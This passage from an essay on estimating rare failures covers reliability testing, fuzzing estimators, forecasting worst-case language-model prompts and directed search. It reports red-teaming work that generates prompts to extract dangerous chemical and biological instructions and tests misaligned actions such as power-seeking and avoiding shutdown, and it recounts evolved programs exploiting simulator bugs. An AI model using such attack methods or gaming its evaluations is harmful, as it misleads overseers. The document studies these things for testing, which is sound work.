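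Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models use a program's fault history to predict its reliability after the latest repair, so testers don't have to start counting again. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one repair to less than 0.08% after six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the one-in-a-billion standard for software that handles ten inputs a second. They calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A growth model can make testing more efficient, but the last faults show up so rarely that testers still have to wait for them.

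The other way is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system accepts the majority answer, so it fails only if at least two programs are wrong about the same input. If each program fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion. Engineers could calculate this rate from the individual programs' failure rates without ever observing the system fail.

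But programmers tend to have trouble with the same things. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers confirmed the result in later experiments. All these experiments used fairly unreliable programs, because more reliable ones would have produced no joint failures to count.

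For very reliable programs, even a century of testing could mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. After 100 years without a joint failure, the most likely outcome, testers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system rarely receives inputs and each one can be tested quickly, a short test can cover a long period of use. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years shrink to 16 days. They thought this irrelevant to flight control, where the software already needs most of the computer's speed. The robot's simulator is a more promising case, since it completes a delivery in a second. To show a failure rate below one in a billion deliveries, the company needs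 three billion runs without a failure, which would take a hundred computers about a year. That is feasible, but the result applies to real deliveries only if fewer than one in a billion goes wrong for a reason that the simulator leaves out.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but another part of the standard acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

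### Estimating what has not appeared yet

The rule of three applies when no run failed. If some runs failed, the testers can look at how often each kind of failure occurred. Many kinds that occurred only once suggest that there are other kinds the tests haven't found.

The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds of event that have not yet appeared, as

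missing mass ≈ f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. As The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

Suppose the robot makes 10,000 simulated deliveries and twelve kinds of failure occur exactly once, such as mistaking a reflection in a puddle for a kerb. The estimated chance that the next run reveals a new kind of failure is then 12/10,000, or 0.12%, which is roughly one new kind every 830 runs.

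This works because the next run is a random draw like the 10,000 already made. Twelve of those runs each contained a kind of failure that none of the other 9,999 had, so the chance that the next run contains a new kind should be about 12 in 10,000.

An estimate based on twelve events is rough, since another 10,000 runs could easily have produced eight or sixteen. It also depends on how the engineers classify failures. If they group eight of the twelve together as "misjudged the kerb", the estimate drops to 0.04%, though the robot is no safer. A missing mass of 0.12% could be one unseen kind of failure that occurs in 0.12% of deliveries, or 1,200 kinds that each occur once in a million deliveries. The formula doesn't estimate how many of those kinds would injure somebody.

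### Software faults as undiscovered species

Ecologists have used such estimates for decades, because a biologist who catches insects in a rainforest will always miss some rare species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, a form of testing in which one program, the fuzzer, feeds another huge numbers of partly random inputs. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species is the path it takes through the code.

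Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, but no crashes. It had seen 447 of the paths only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. Böhme treats these figures as upper limits on the risk of a crash, because an input that crashed the program would count as taking a new path, and the figures cover new paths of every kind.

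If the inputs were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the rule of three would give a much lower limit, about 0.05 in a million for 63.6 million inputs without a crash. The species estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing, because it shows how much of the program's behaviour the tester has not yet seen.

Böhme also estimated how many paths remained. The formula, which ecologists call Chao1, uses f₂, the number of species seen exactly twice:

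unseen species ≈ f₁²/(2f₂)

After 12 hours the fuzzer had seen 70 paths twice, which implies about 1,430 unseen paths. It had therefore found an estimated 77.6% of all the paths it could reach. After 24 hours the estimate was about 98%, and Böhme suggests that a tester might reasonably stop there. That estimate was too high, because it implied a total of about 5,200 paths and the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

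Ecologists also use these methods to predict what further sampling will find, and usually advise against forecasting beyond twice the present sample size. Böhme tested such forecasts on the share of the program's statements that the fuzzer had run. Eight of eleven were within one percentage point of the true figure, including one that extended ten times as far ahead. But after ten minutes, with 70.5% of the statements covered, the method predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, when the true figure was 83.3%. This forecast was well within the ecologists' limit, but it failed because AFL had changed its behaviour. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and varies them further, so one lucky discovery can lead it to a whole new part of the program.

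The species estimates assume that each kind has a fixed probability of turning up. Böhme acknowledged in 2018 that AFL violates this assumption, but found that the errors shrank as testing went on. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) found that the standard estimators systematically and substantially understate the true risk for fuzzers that learn from their discoveries. An engineer who trusts these estimators might stop a test that still needs to run orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and Liyanage proposed new estimators to correct the bias. Lee and Böhme had a paper on the problem, *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, on the programme of a software engineering conference in April 2026.

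Adding computing power is an inefficient way to reduce the remaining risk. Böhme and Falk found in *Fuzzing* that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding linearly more new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Each additional bug might require doubling the number of machines.

### Rare outputs of language models

A developer may test a language model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to people who send it billions. If none of the thousand produces a dangerous answer, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%, or three million failures per billion prompts. Unlike with the robot, testers can often see how close a language model came to an output it did not produce, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

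Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to use this extra information to estimate how often very small models, with one, two or four layers, would choose a particular token when given random text of a specified kind, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They first measured the true rates by running over four billion inputs, and selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then used each method to estimate those rates from only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost never produce a token whose true rate was one in a million or one in a billion, so it could not distinguish between those two rates.

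The methods that worked best sampled inputs likely to produce the token and then corrected for the bias. These methods must find examples of the rare output, which may be very hard, so Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity. One method splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, assumes they are independent, and combines each first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than the biased sampling. The gain depends on assuming independence, the same kind of assumption that Butler and Finelli criticised in redundant software. Two parts can be uncorrelated in ordinary samples and still depend on each other in rare cases.

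### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom were at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. A prompt that gets a refusal 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. An ordinary test would record it as safe, but it is much more worrying than a prompt with a probability of one in a trillion.

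The next step is to work out how high the elicitation probability of the worst prompt will be when there are many more prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

According to extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. In the Gumbel pattern, the expected highest score among n prompts rises linearly with the logarithm of n. Jones and colleagues fit this linear relationship to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

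A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that the worst of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ and the tenth worst has 10⁻⁶. The tenth worst of 1,000 is roughly as bad as the worst of 100, so increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 5, or by a sixth. If the scores lie on a straight line, every further tenfold increase reduces it by another sixth, to about 4.2 for 10,000 prompts and 3.5 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore elicit the behavior about once in 3,000 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 for the worst test prompt.

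Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too.

In the main experiment, researchers generated 100,000 prompts intended to obtain instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they measured the probability that the model would output one specific harmful sentence. Based on 100 to 1,000 of the prompts for a substance, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

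The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. These misses may matter less than they seem, because many of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

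In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. For these questions, the researchers varied the model's general instructions instead of the user's request. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

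The experiments tested forecasts at most three orders of magnitude ahead, because checking a forecast about a billion prompts would mean running a billion prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale, since the line needs to be only a little longer on a logarithmic plot. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because a line that fits well in the range testers can check may bend beyond it. If one prompt in ten million uses an unusual trick that works nearly every time, the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts are unlikely to reveal it.

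The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by sampling from past use, as OpenAI does when it replays old conversations to make forecasts about new models. But Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their prompts to a new model, and that people may use a more capable model in new ways. The researchers' experiments did not test how accurate the forecasts remain after such changes.

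### Where the sampling never goes

Every fuzzer has inputs it cannot generate. One that produces only valid files, or only files below a certain size, would miss a dangerous fault that only a damaged or enormous file triggers. Böhme compares this to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh, and restricts all his estimates to inputs the fuzzer can produce. The limit of what a fuzzer can reach cannot be worked out in general. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that determining precisely and efficiently which code a fuzzer can reach would solve the problem of verifying software.

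The same restriction applies to the robot. Let u be the share of real deliveries that the simulator can never produce, such as those with dogs on long leads. Nothing in the tests rules out that the robot fails on all of them, so the most that n clean runs can establish is

failure rate < (1 − u) × 3/n + u

The replay of a million everyday deliveries leaves out 5% of real use, so even if no run fails, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is just over 5%. If dogs on long leads appear in one delivery in a thousand and the simulator leaves them out, the limit is 0.1003% after a million runs without a failure and still 0.1% after a billion.

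More simulated runs can't reduce u or measure it. To measure it, the company has to inspect real deliveries. If it inspects 3,000 at random and the simulator could have produced every one, then by the rule of three u is below 0.1%, as long as the streets and the people on them stay the same. To show that u is below three in a million, the company would have to inspect a million real deliveries with the same result, and it built the simulator to avoid making that many trips on real streets.

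## Can a directed search find the failures that random sampling misses?

Most runs in a random sample use configurations in which nothing goes wrong. If the robot fails on one delivery in a million, a million random runs will contain about one failure, and the other runs won't help the testers decide where to look next. A directed search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, so it needs more information from each run than pass or fail, such as how close the robot came to failing.

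### Evolving a dangerous street

The robot's engineers could look for collisions with an evolutionary algorithm. They score each configuration by the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian, and treat smaller distances as better. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw 100 configurations at random, simulate them and record their scores.
2. Select the 20 with the smallest distances as parents.
3. Make 100 new configurations. For each, take some of the twelve settings from one parent and the rest from another (crossover), then change one or two settings at random (mutation).
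4. Simulate the new configurations, keep the best 100 of the old and new ones together, and return to step 2.

A million runs allow about 10,000 rounds. Suppose the robot passes within 1.4 metres of someone on a crowded pavement, and within 1.6 metres on a narrow pavement when its camera is dirty. A configuration that combines all three conditions might bring it within 0.6 metres. None of these runs ends in a collision, so a pass-or-fail test would give them all the same result, but the algorithm can use the distances to search for configurations that bring the robot closer to people.

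Selection also removes variety. If the number of surviving near-copies of one configuration doubles each round, they fill all 100 places after seven rounds, because 2⁷ is 128. From then on, nearly every run is a variation on the same crowded, narrow street, and the engineers may collect thousands of collisions that all have the same cause.

The score can even steer the search away from other failures. As before, the robot slides off the kerb when slope, wetness and parcel weight are all high. There is a 55% chance that at least one of the first 100 configurations causes a slide. But a robot that slides into the road moves away from the people on the pavement, so the configuration scores poorly and the algorithm discards it. A million random runs would include about 8,000 slides, while the directed search might include one or two at the start and hardly any afterwards.

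A directed search can also stall at a local optimum. Suppose the best configuration so far brings the robot within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian. If either the camera gets dirty or satellite positioning fails, the robot slows down and relies on the other. Either change alone increases the distance to 0.9 metres, but both together cause a collision. A search that changes one setting at a time and accepts only improvements will never find that collision. There are 5,346 ways to change two settings at once, so if only one of them causes the collision, a search that changes two at a time will need thousands of attempts. There are 160,380 ways to change three settings at once.

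### Deception and novelty

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. A score based on the distance between the fingers would fall during this necessary step.

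Programmers have several ways of making deception less harmful. They can restrict competition to similar candidates, so that unusual ones survive, or they can set a series of easier goals that lead up to the hard one. The second method requires them to know the stepping stones in advance. Lehman and Stanley argue that none of these methods repairs a misleading score, and propose ignoring the goal altogether. Their novelty search rewards a candidate x for behaving differently from earlier ones:

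novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ distance(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is most similar to that of x, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search, which rewards robots for finishing in new places, on neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the hard maze, a dead end lies close to the goal, so a robot that gets stuck there scores well for distance. Evolution that rewarded closeness to the goal solved this maze in 3 of 40 attempts, while novelty search solved it in 39 of 40. When they selected parents at random, evolution succeeded four times, so rewarding closeness was no better than random selection.

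Novelty search suits the maze because the walls limit the places where a robot can finish, and one of those places is the goal. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the method is no panacea. When they opened the outer wall, it rarely succeeded, since robots could keep reaching new places outside.

For the delivery robot, novelty search would probably keep the first slide into the road, because no earlier run ended there. But the engineers still have to decide which differences matter. If they compare final positions to the millimetre, almost every run counts as new, and the search will not favour a slide over another uneventful delivery.

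### The best candidate in each cell

*Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for candidates that are both high-scoring and varied. It sorts candidates into a grid of user-chosen features and keeps the best one in each cell. The robot's engineers might choose wetness and number of pedestrians, with ten levels each, which makes 100 cells. The algorithm picks an occupied cell, mutates a copy of its configuration, simulates the result and assigns it to the cell that matches its features. It keeps the new configuration if that cell is empty or holds one with a lower score. A mediocre configuration can therefore survive if nothing better has been found for its cell, and one of its descendants may later become the best in a different cell.

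The grid guarantees variety only in the features on its axes. A slide on a wet pavement falls in the same cell as near-collisions on equally wet pavements, and the search keeps the near-collisions because the score is still the distance to a pedestrian. The engineers could give slides their own cells by adding the robot's final distance from the kerb as a feature, but they would first have to suspect that the robot might leave the pavement. They also can't add every feature they think of, because six features with ten levels each make a million cells, and their whole budget would allow only one run per cell.

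Directed search is most useful for cells that random generation rarely reaches. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) compared ten ways to generate text strings that varied in length and number of digits. Repeated random sampling was competitive with hill climbing, a search that moves to better neighbours, but hill climbing covered more of the grid, including short and medium strings with as many digits as possible. A generator that picks characters at random, with a one-in-ten chance of a digit, produces ten digits in a row once in ten billion attempts, while a search that can add one digit at a time does so easily.

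Researchers also use such grids to find prompts that make language models misbehave. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan and colleagues put types of harm, such as fraud, on one axis and styles of attack, such as role play, on the other. One language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit another cell, and a second judges whether the new prompt gets a more harmful answer than the old one. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps many prompts in each cell instead of one. Against one small model it collected 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 for the original method. On a standard collection of harmful requests, its attacks succeeded 81.1% of the time on average across twelve models. However many prompts each cell holds, the grid still has no cell for a type of harm that nobody put on the axis.

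### When does direction beat chance?

The best evidence for directed search comes from a replication of MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for systems that make a series of decisions, such as a program that drives a car. MDPFuzz stores starting situations and favours those in which a small change makes a large difference to the system's performance. It keeps a changed situation if the system did worse in it or behaved in a new way.

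Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rewrote MDPFuzz and compared it with random testing on seven systems, using 5,000 tests each time. MDPFuzz found more failures in six of the seven, but did no better than random testing on a simulated lunar lander. The lander failed in about 0.5% of starting situations, which made it by far the hardest case. A check of four million evenly spaced starting situations showed that its failures clustered together, which might have been expected to help a search.

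Mazouni and Gotlieb found that MDPFuzz works better without its preference for new behaviour, which its developers had credited with part of its success. The simpler version found at least as many failures in every case, and 175% more on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones and small aircraft. It was also much faster, because MDPFuzz usually spent more time calculating how new a behaviour was than running tests.

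A search can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. In two of the seven systems, the failures from random testing seemed more varied, while the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters. This evidence is tentative because it comes from a two-dimensional plot of data with up to 406 dimensions.

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (2024), Sorokin, Safin and Nejati measured the spread of failures directly. One system they tested was an industrial program that parks a car while a pedestrian crosses its path. The search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian set off. It scored each test on how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast the car was moving at that moment. A search of this kind looks for the Pareto front, the set of tests that no other test beats on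 one score without doing worse on another.

With two scores, the front is at most a curve, while the failures fill an area because they include every close pass above a certain speed. Sorokin and colleagues argue that a curve cannot cover an area well, so the closer the search gets to the front, the worse it represents the failures. This argument applies only to where the search ends up. The search may find many other failures on the way, so their experiments matter more than the geometric argument.

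One study first tested a grid of evenly spaced configurations to map the failures. It then scored each search by the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure the search had found. Lower scores are better, and the measure penalises a search that misses a whole region. In the study's illustration, finding several failures in only one of two regions scores 0.237, while finding a handful spread over both scores 0.163.

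The evolutionary search never beat random testing on this measure. On the parking system, it was worse under one definition of failure and equal under two stricter ones. On a program that reads handwritten digits, it was worse under all three definitions. Rewarding variety and regularly adding new random candidates closed about half of the average gap. Both systems had to be small enough to map in advance, so the result may not hold for a space like the robot's, where random testing would leave much larger areas untested.

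The result also depends on what the testers want to find. *TESTNAV* (2026) uses a Pareto search to find combinations of distortions that harm a system's performance while keeping its input faithful to the original. The aim is to find the whole Pareto front, which is the set of best trade-offs between those two goals. In a case with a broad front, the search scored 0.704 on a measure of how efficiently it found the front, compared with 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search that always moved to the best neighbour.

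Random testing has matched directed search in ordinary software too. According to *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023), random testing does at least as well as more sophisticated techniques on container classes, which store collections of data.

### Switching between two kinds of search

A tester can try to find as many failures as a directed search does, with the variety of random testing. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) divides the possibility space into boxes and records how many tests each box has received and how many of them ended in failure. As long as failures keep coming, it makes small changes to promising scenarios. When the failure rate over a recent window of tests drops below a threshold, it moves to untried boxes, usually choosing one next to a box with many failures and otherwise choosing at random.

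Chu and colleagues report that DiCriTest found 56.23% more failures than MDPFuzz on average. The five gains behind this average were 20%, 22%, 25%, 31% and 183%, so the typical gain was closer to 25%. The results for ACAS Xu, after 100,000 tests with each method, show what happened to variety:

| Method | Failures found | Boxes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | about 358 | 303 |
| MDPFuzz | about 799 | 98 |
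| DiCriTest | 973 | 135 |

DiCriTest found nearly three times as many failures as random testing but covered less than half as many boxes. The same trade-off appeared in a task where several agents share a space. On a walking robot, DiCriTest found more failures than random testing and also covered more boxes.

MDPFuzz is also a weak baseline. On ACAS Xu, DiCriTest beat it by 22%, while the simpler fuzzer in Mazouni and Gotlieb's study beat it by 175%. The two studies used different settings, so these percentages are not directly comparable, but Chu and colleagues did not test DiCriTest against the simpler fuzzer. They also tuned DiCriTest on ACAS Xu. With 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the search near known failures, it found 752, 585, 636, 718, 973 and 820 failures, respectively, and they chose 80%. The uneven counts suggest that luck may have contributed to the best result.

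### Tasks that nobody could do

A search that rewards failure may return many tasks that no system could complete. If a builder's skip blocks the entire pavement, for example, even the best delivery robot will fail. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIProbe, a tool that tries to separate such tasks from mistakes by the system.

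AIProbe generates its tests by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads them evenly over the range of each parameter. With ten runs for the delivery robot, every setting of every parameter would appear exactly once. The sweep in the first section also used each setting once, but Latin hypercube sampling shuffles the combinations. It does not use earlier failures to choose later tests.

AIProbe then gives each task to a planner, a separate program that can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's representation of the world. The planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. If the planner finds a safe solution and the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the planner finds none, a more systematic search checks whether the task is impossible.

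Mehta and colleagues applied this to four systems with 10,000 tasks each. Besides ACAS Xu, they were a group of agents that must spread out without colliding (Coop Navi), the video game Flappy Bird, and a grid on which an agent must avoid lava:

| System | Impossible tasks | Agent errors | Unresolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 25 | 263 | 0 |
| Coop Navi | 48 | 98 | about 14 |
| Flappy Bird | 933 | 268 | about 7,700 |
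| Lava | 6,815 | 0 | 0 |

In the lava world, all 6,815 of the agent's failures were on impossible tasks, so a tester who counted only failures would have concluded that the agent was terrible.

AIProbe's verdict of "impossible" is less certain than its verdict of "agent error", because one safe solution proves that a task is possible, while failing to find one proves little unless the search was exhaustive. In a comparison with a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's planner labeled 817 Flappy Bird tasks impossible, while a breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences of actions before longer ones, could prove this for only 20. AIProbe also can't determine whether the agent or the task caused a failure when the same actions sometimes lead to different results, as they do in the walking-robot simulator and on a real street.

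AIProbe's even sampling found more distinct failures than MDPFuzz and a newer fuzzer, CureFuzz, in four of five systems, although the fuzzers ran for twelve hours and tried many more configurations. In ACAS Xu, CureFuzz triggered 268 failures, but only 17 were distinct, compared with 54 for AIProbe. This is good evidence that fuzzers trigger the same failures repeatedly, but weaker evidence about which method finds more agent mistakes, because the counts include impossible tasks. The paper's totals for AIProbe's failures in ACAS Xu also range from 54 to 483 across analyses, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

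Mehta and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to write 10,000 tasks on which the agent would probably fail. In ACAS Xu, GPT-4o's tasks caused about ten times as many failures as AIProbe's but covered about an eightieth as much of the space. In Coop Navi, the two sets of tasks gave almost the same results.

### Searching for failures and still measuring their rate

A directed search finds failures far more often than they occur in use, so its failure rate says nothing about the robot's reliability. Importance sampling avoids this problem. Testers deliberately draw dangerous configurations more often than they occur, then give each one a smaller weight in the result. If P(x) is how often configuration x occurs in use and Q(x) is how often the testers draw it, they estimate the failure probability from n runs as

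(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Wu and Hilton's best methods for language models used the same kind of correction.

In the flat, dry city, one delivery in 100,000 falls in the slippery block, where the robot always slides off the kerb. Suppose the testers draw half of their runs from that block. Each slide gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. A thousand runs include about 500 slides, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.00002/1,000, which matches the true rate of one in 100,000. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million runs to be as precise.

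The saving in runs depends on knowing where the danger is. Suppose the robot also fails in one delivery in 10,000 for a reason nobody suspects, and the testers draw the other half of their runs in proportion to ordinary use. The thousand runs then have a 95% chance of missing the second problem. If they miss it, the testers would report a failure rate of about one in 100,000 with a small standard error, when the true rate is eleven times higher. The estimate is correct on average only because the remaining 5% of such tests would greatly overestimate the rate. If the testers never draw a type of configuration that can fail, the estimate is too low even on average.

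Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The surrounding cars mostly drove as people do in recorded traffic, but at critical moments a trained neural network made dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in, more likely. To correct for this bias, the researchers divided each manoeuvre's probability in normal traffic by its probability in the test at each of these moments, then weighted the run by the product of these ratios.

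A product of hundreds of ratios can vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate, which is one reason to interfere only at critical moments. Those moments are rare, so data from ordinary driving consists almost entirely of uneventful ones. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments before training their network. They claimed that their method made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. The correction converts the results back to the researchers' model of normal traffic, so the estimate will still be wrong if real drivers behave differently from that model.

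### No free lunch

Since random testing sometimes matches sophisticated searches, it is tempting to explain the results with a famous theorem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready considered a finite set of configurations and a finite set of possible scores. A function f assigns a score to every configuration. Let d be the sequence of scores that a search sees in its first m tests, not counting repeats. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any sequence d,

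Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible function f. It follows that all algorithms perform equally well on average over all functions, by any measure that depends only on the scores they have seen.

If each of the robot's trillion configurations can only pass or fail, there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible sets of results. Among the sets that agree with the tests so far, exactly half have any given untested configuration failing. Across these sets, a collision on a wet slope therefore provides no information about a slightly wetter slope, and no rule for choosing the next test is better than another.

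But real robots aren't drawn at random from this set. In nearly all the assignments, about half of the configurations fail, in no pattern, whereas the slippery block is small and compact. A search that looks near known failures can exploit that compactness. The theorem implies that a search can have an advantage only if its assumptions fit the problem, and that an advantage on some functions comes with an equal disadvantage on others. It does not imply that random testing is as good as directed search on real systems, or that we cannot know which search will do better.

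The theorem also doesn't account for the time it takes to choose each test. In practice, this time can determine whether a directed search beats random sampling, as it did when MDPFuzz spent longer measuring novelty than testing. The disappointing results in this section also have more specific explanations, such as scores that pull a search towards one kind of failure.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

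A search can also succeed by exploiting mistakes in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, collects dozens of anecdotes from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them. In one, a researcher was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed, and programs scored higher for braking gently. Some programs applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero, so they received a perfect score for a landing that would have killed the pilot.

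In another case, programs played a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved to make moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to represent a board large enough to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a win for the program that made the move.

Random testing encounters such errors too, but only in proportion to how common they are. Suppose the delivery robot's simulator has a bug that places a pedestrian inside the robot in one configuration in a million. A million random runs would include about one of these false collisions. The evolutionary algorithm, however, gives a distance of zero the best possible score. If it draws such a configuration, near-copies that trigger the same bug can fill the population within seven rounds.

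The test generator can also contain this kind of error. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that MDPFuzz's original code for Coop Navi stored the situation at the end of each run instead of the one at the beginning, so new tests could start from a situation in which the agents had already failed or finished. With the original code, the preference for new behaviour appeared to help in Coop Navi, as MDPFuzz's developers had reported. After they fixed the errors, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the simpler fuzzer found more failures.

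## How much of its possibility space has biological evolution explored?

Evolution has been searching for about four billion years, and every organism that ever lived was one of its trials. Biologists who ask how much of the possibility space it has explored usually start with proteins, because possible proteins are easy to count. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and organisms commonly use 20 types, so even a short chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10¹³⁰, possible sequences.

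The number of protein sequences that life has produced is harder to estimate. Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?*, calculated an upper limit from bacteria, which far outnumber other organisms. About 10³⁰ bacterial cells are alive at a time, and each has up to about 10,000 genes, which encode its proteins. Dryden and colleagues assumed that all 10³⁴ genes are different, and that each changes into a completely new gene every year for four billion years. That makes 4 × 10⁴³ sequences, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷ of the total.

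Both assumptions are deliberately far too generous, since they set an upper limit. Bacteria of the same species share many genes. *Open questions in origin of life* (Adamala, Anella and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of proteins in living organisms at roughly 10¹³ instead of 10³⁴. Genes also change slowly. The chance that a given letter of DNA mutates is typically below one in 100 million per generation, according to *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* (Currin, Swainston and colleagues, 2014). A gene for 100 amino acids has 300 letters, so on average it goes more than 300,000 generations without a change. Even if all 10¹³ proteins were replaced every year, life would have tried only 4 × 10²² sequences.

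Which estimate is right hardly matters, because each is a tiny fraction of the 10¹³⁰ possibilities. Currin and colleagues point out that a collection of proteins with the mass of the Earth would contain at most 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ different sequences.

### Networks of working proteins

This ratio would be a serious problem if evolution drew sequences at random from the whole space. In 1969 the biologist Frank Salisbury argued that working proteins were so unlikely to arise by mutation that natural selection would have nothing to select. Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, replied that a new protein is normally a slightly altered copy of one that already works. He compared evolution to a game in which the player turns one word into another by changing a letter at a time, and every step must be a real word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Lewis Carroll published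 the game in 1879, according to *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*.

Real words stand for working proteins. If a mutation produces a useless protein, selection usually removes it before a second mutation can make it useful again. Evolution therefore needs working proteins to form a connected network, in which each differs from the next by one amino acid. Maynard Smith stated the condition as

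f × N > 1

where N is the number of proteins that one mutation can produce from a given protein, and f is the share of them that work at least as well in some environment. A chain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours (19 alternatives at each position), but the genetic code limits single mutations to about 1,000 of them. So more than one neighbour in 1,000 has to work. The share of working proteins in the whole space can be far lower, because a neighbour of a working protein is much more likely to work than a random sequence.

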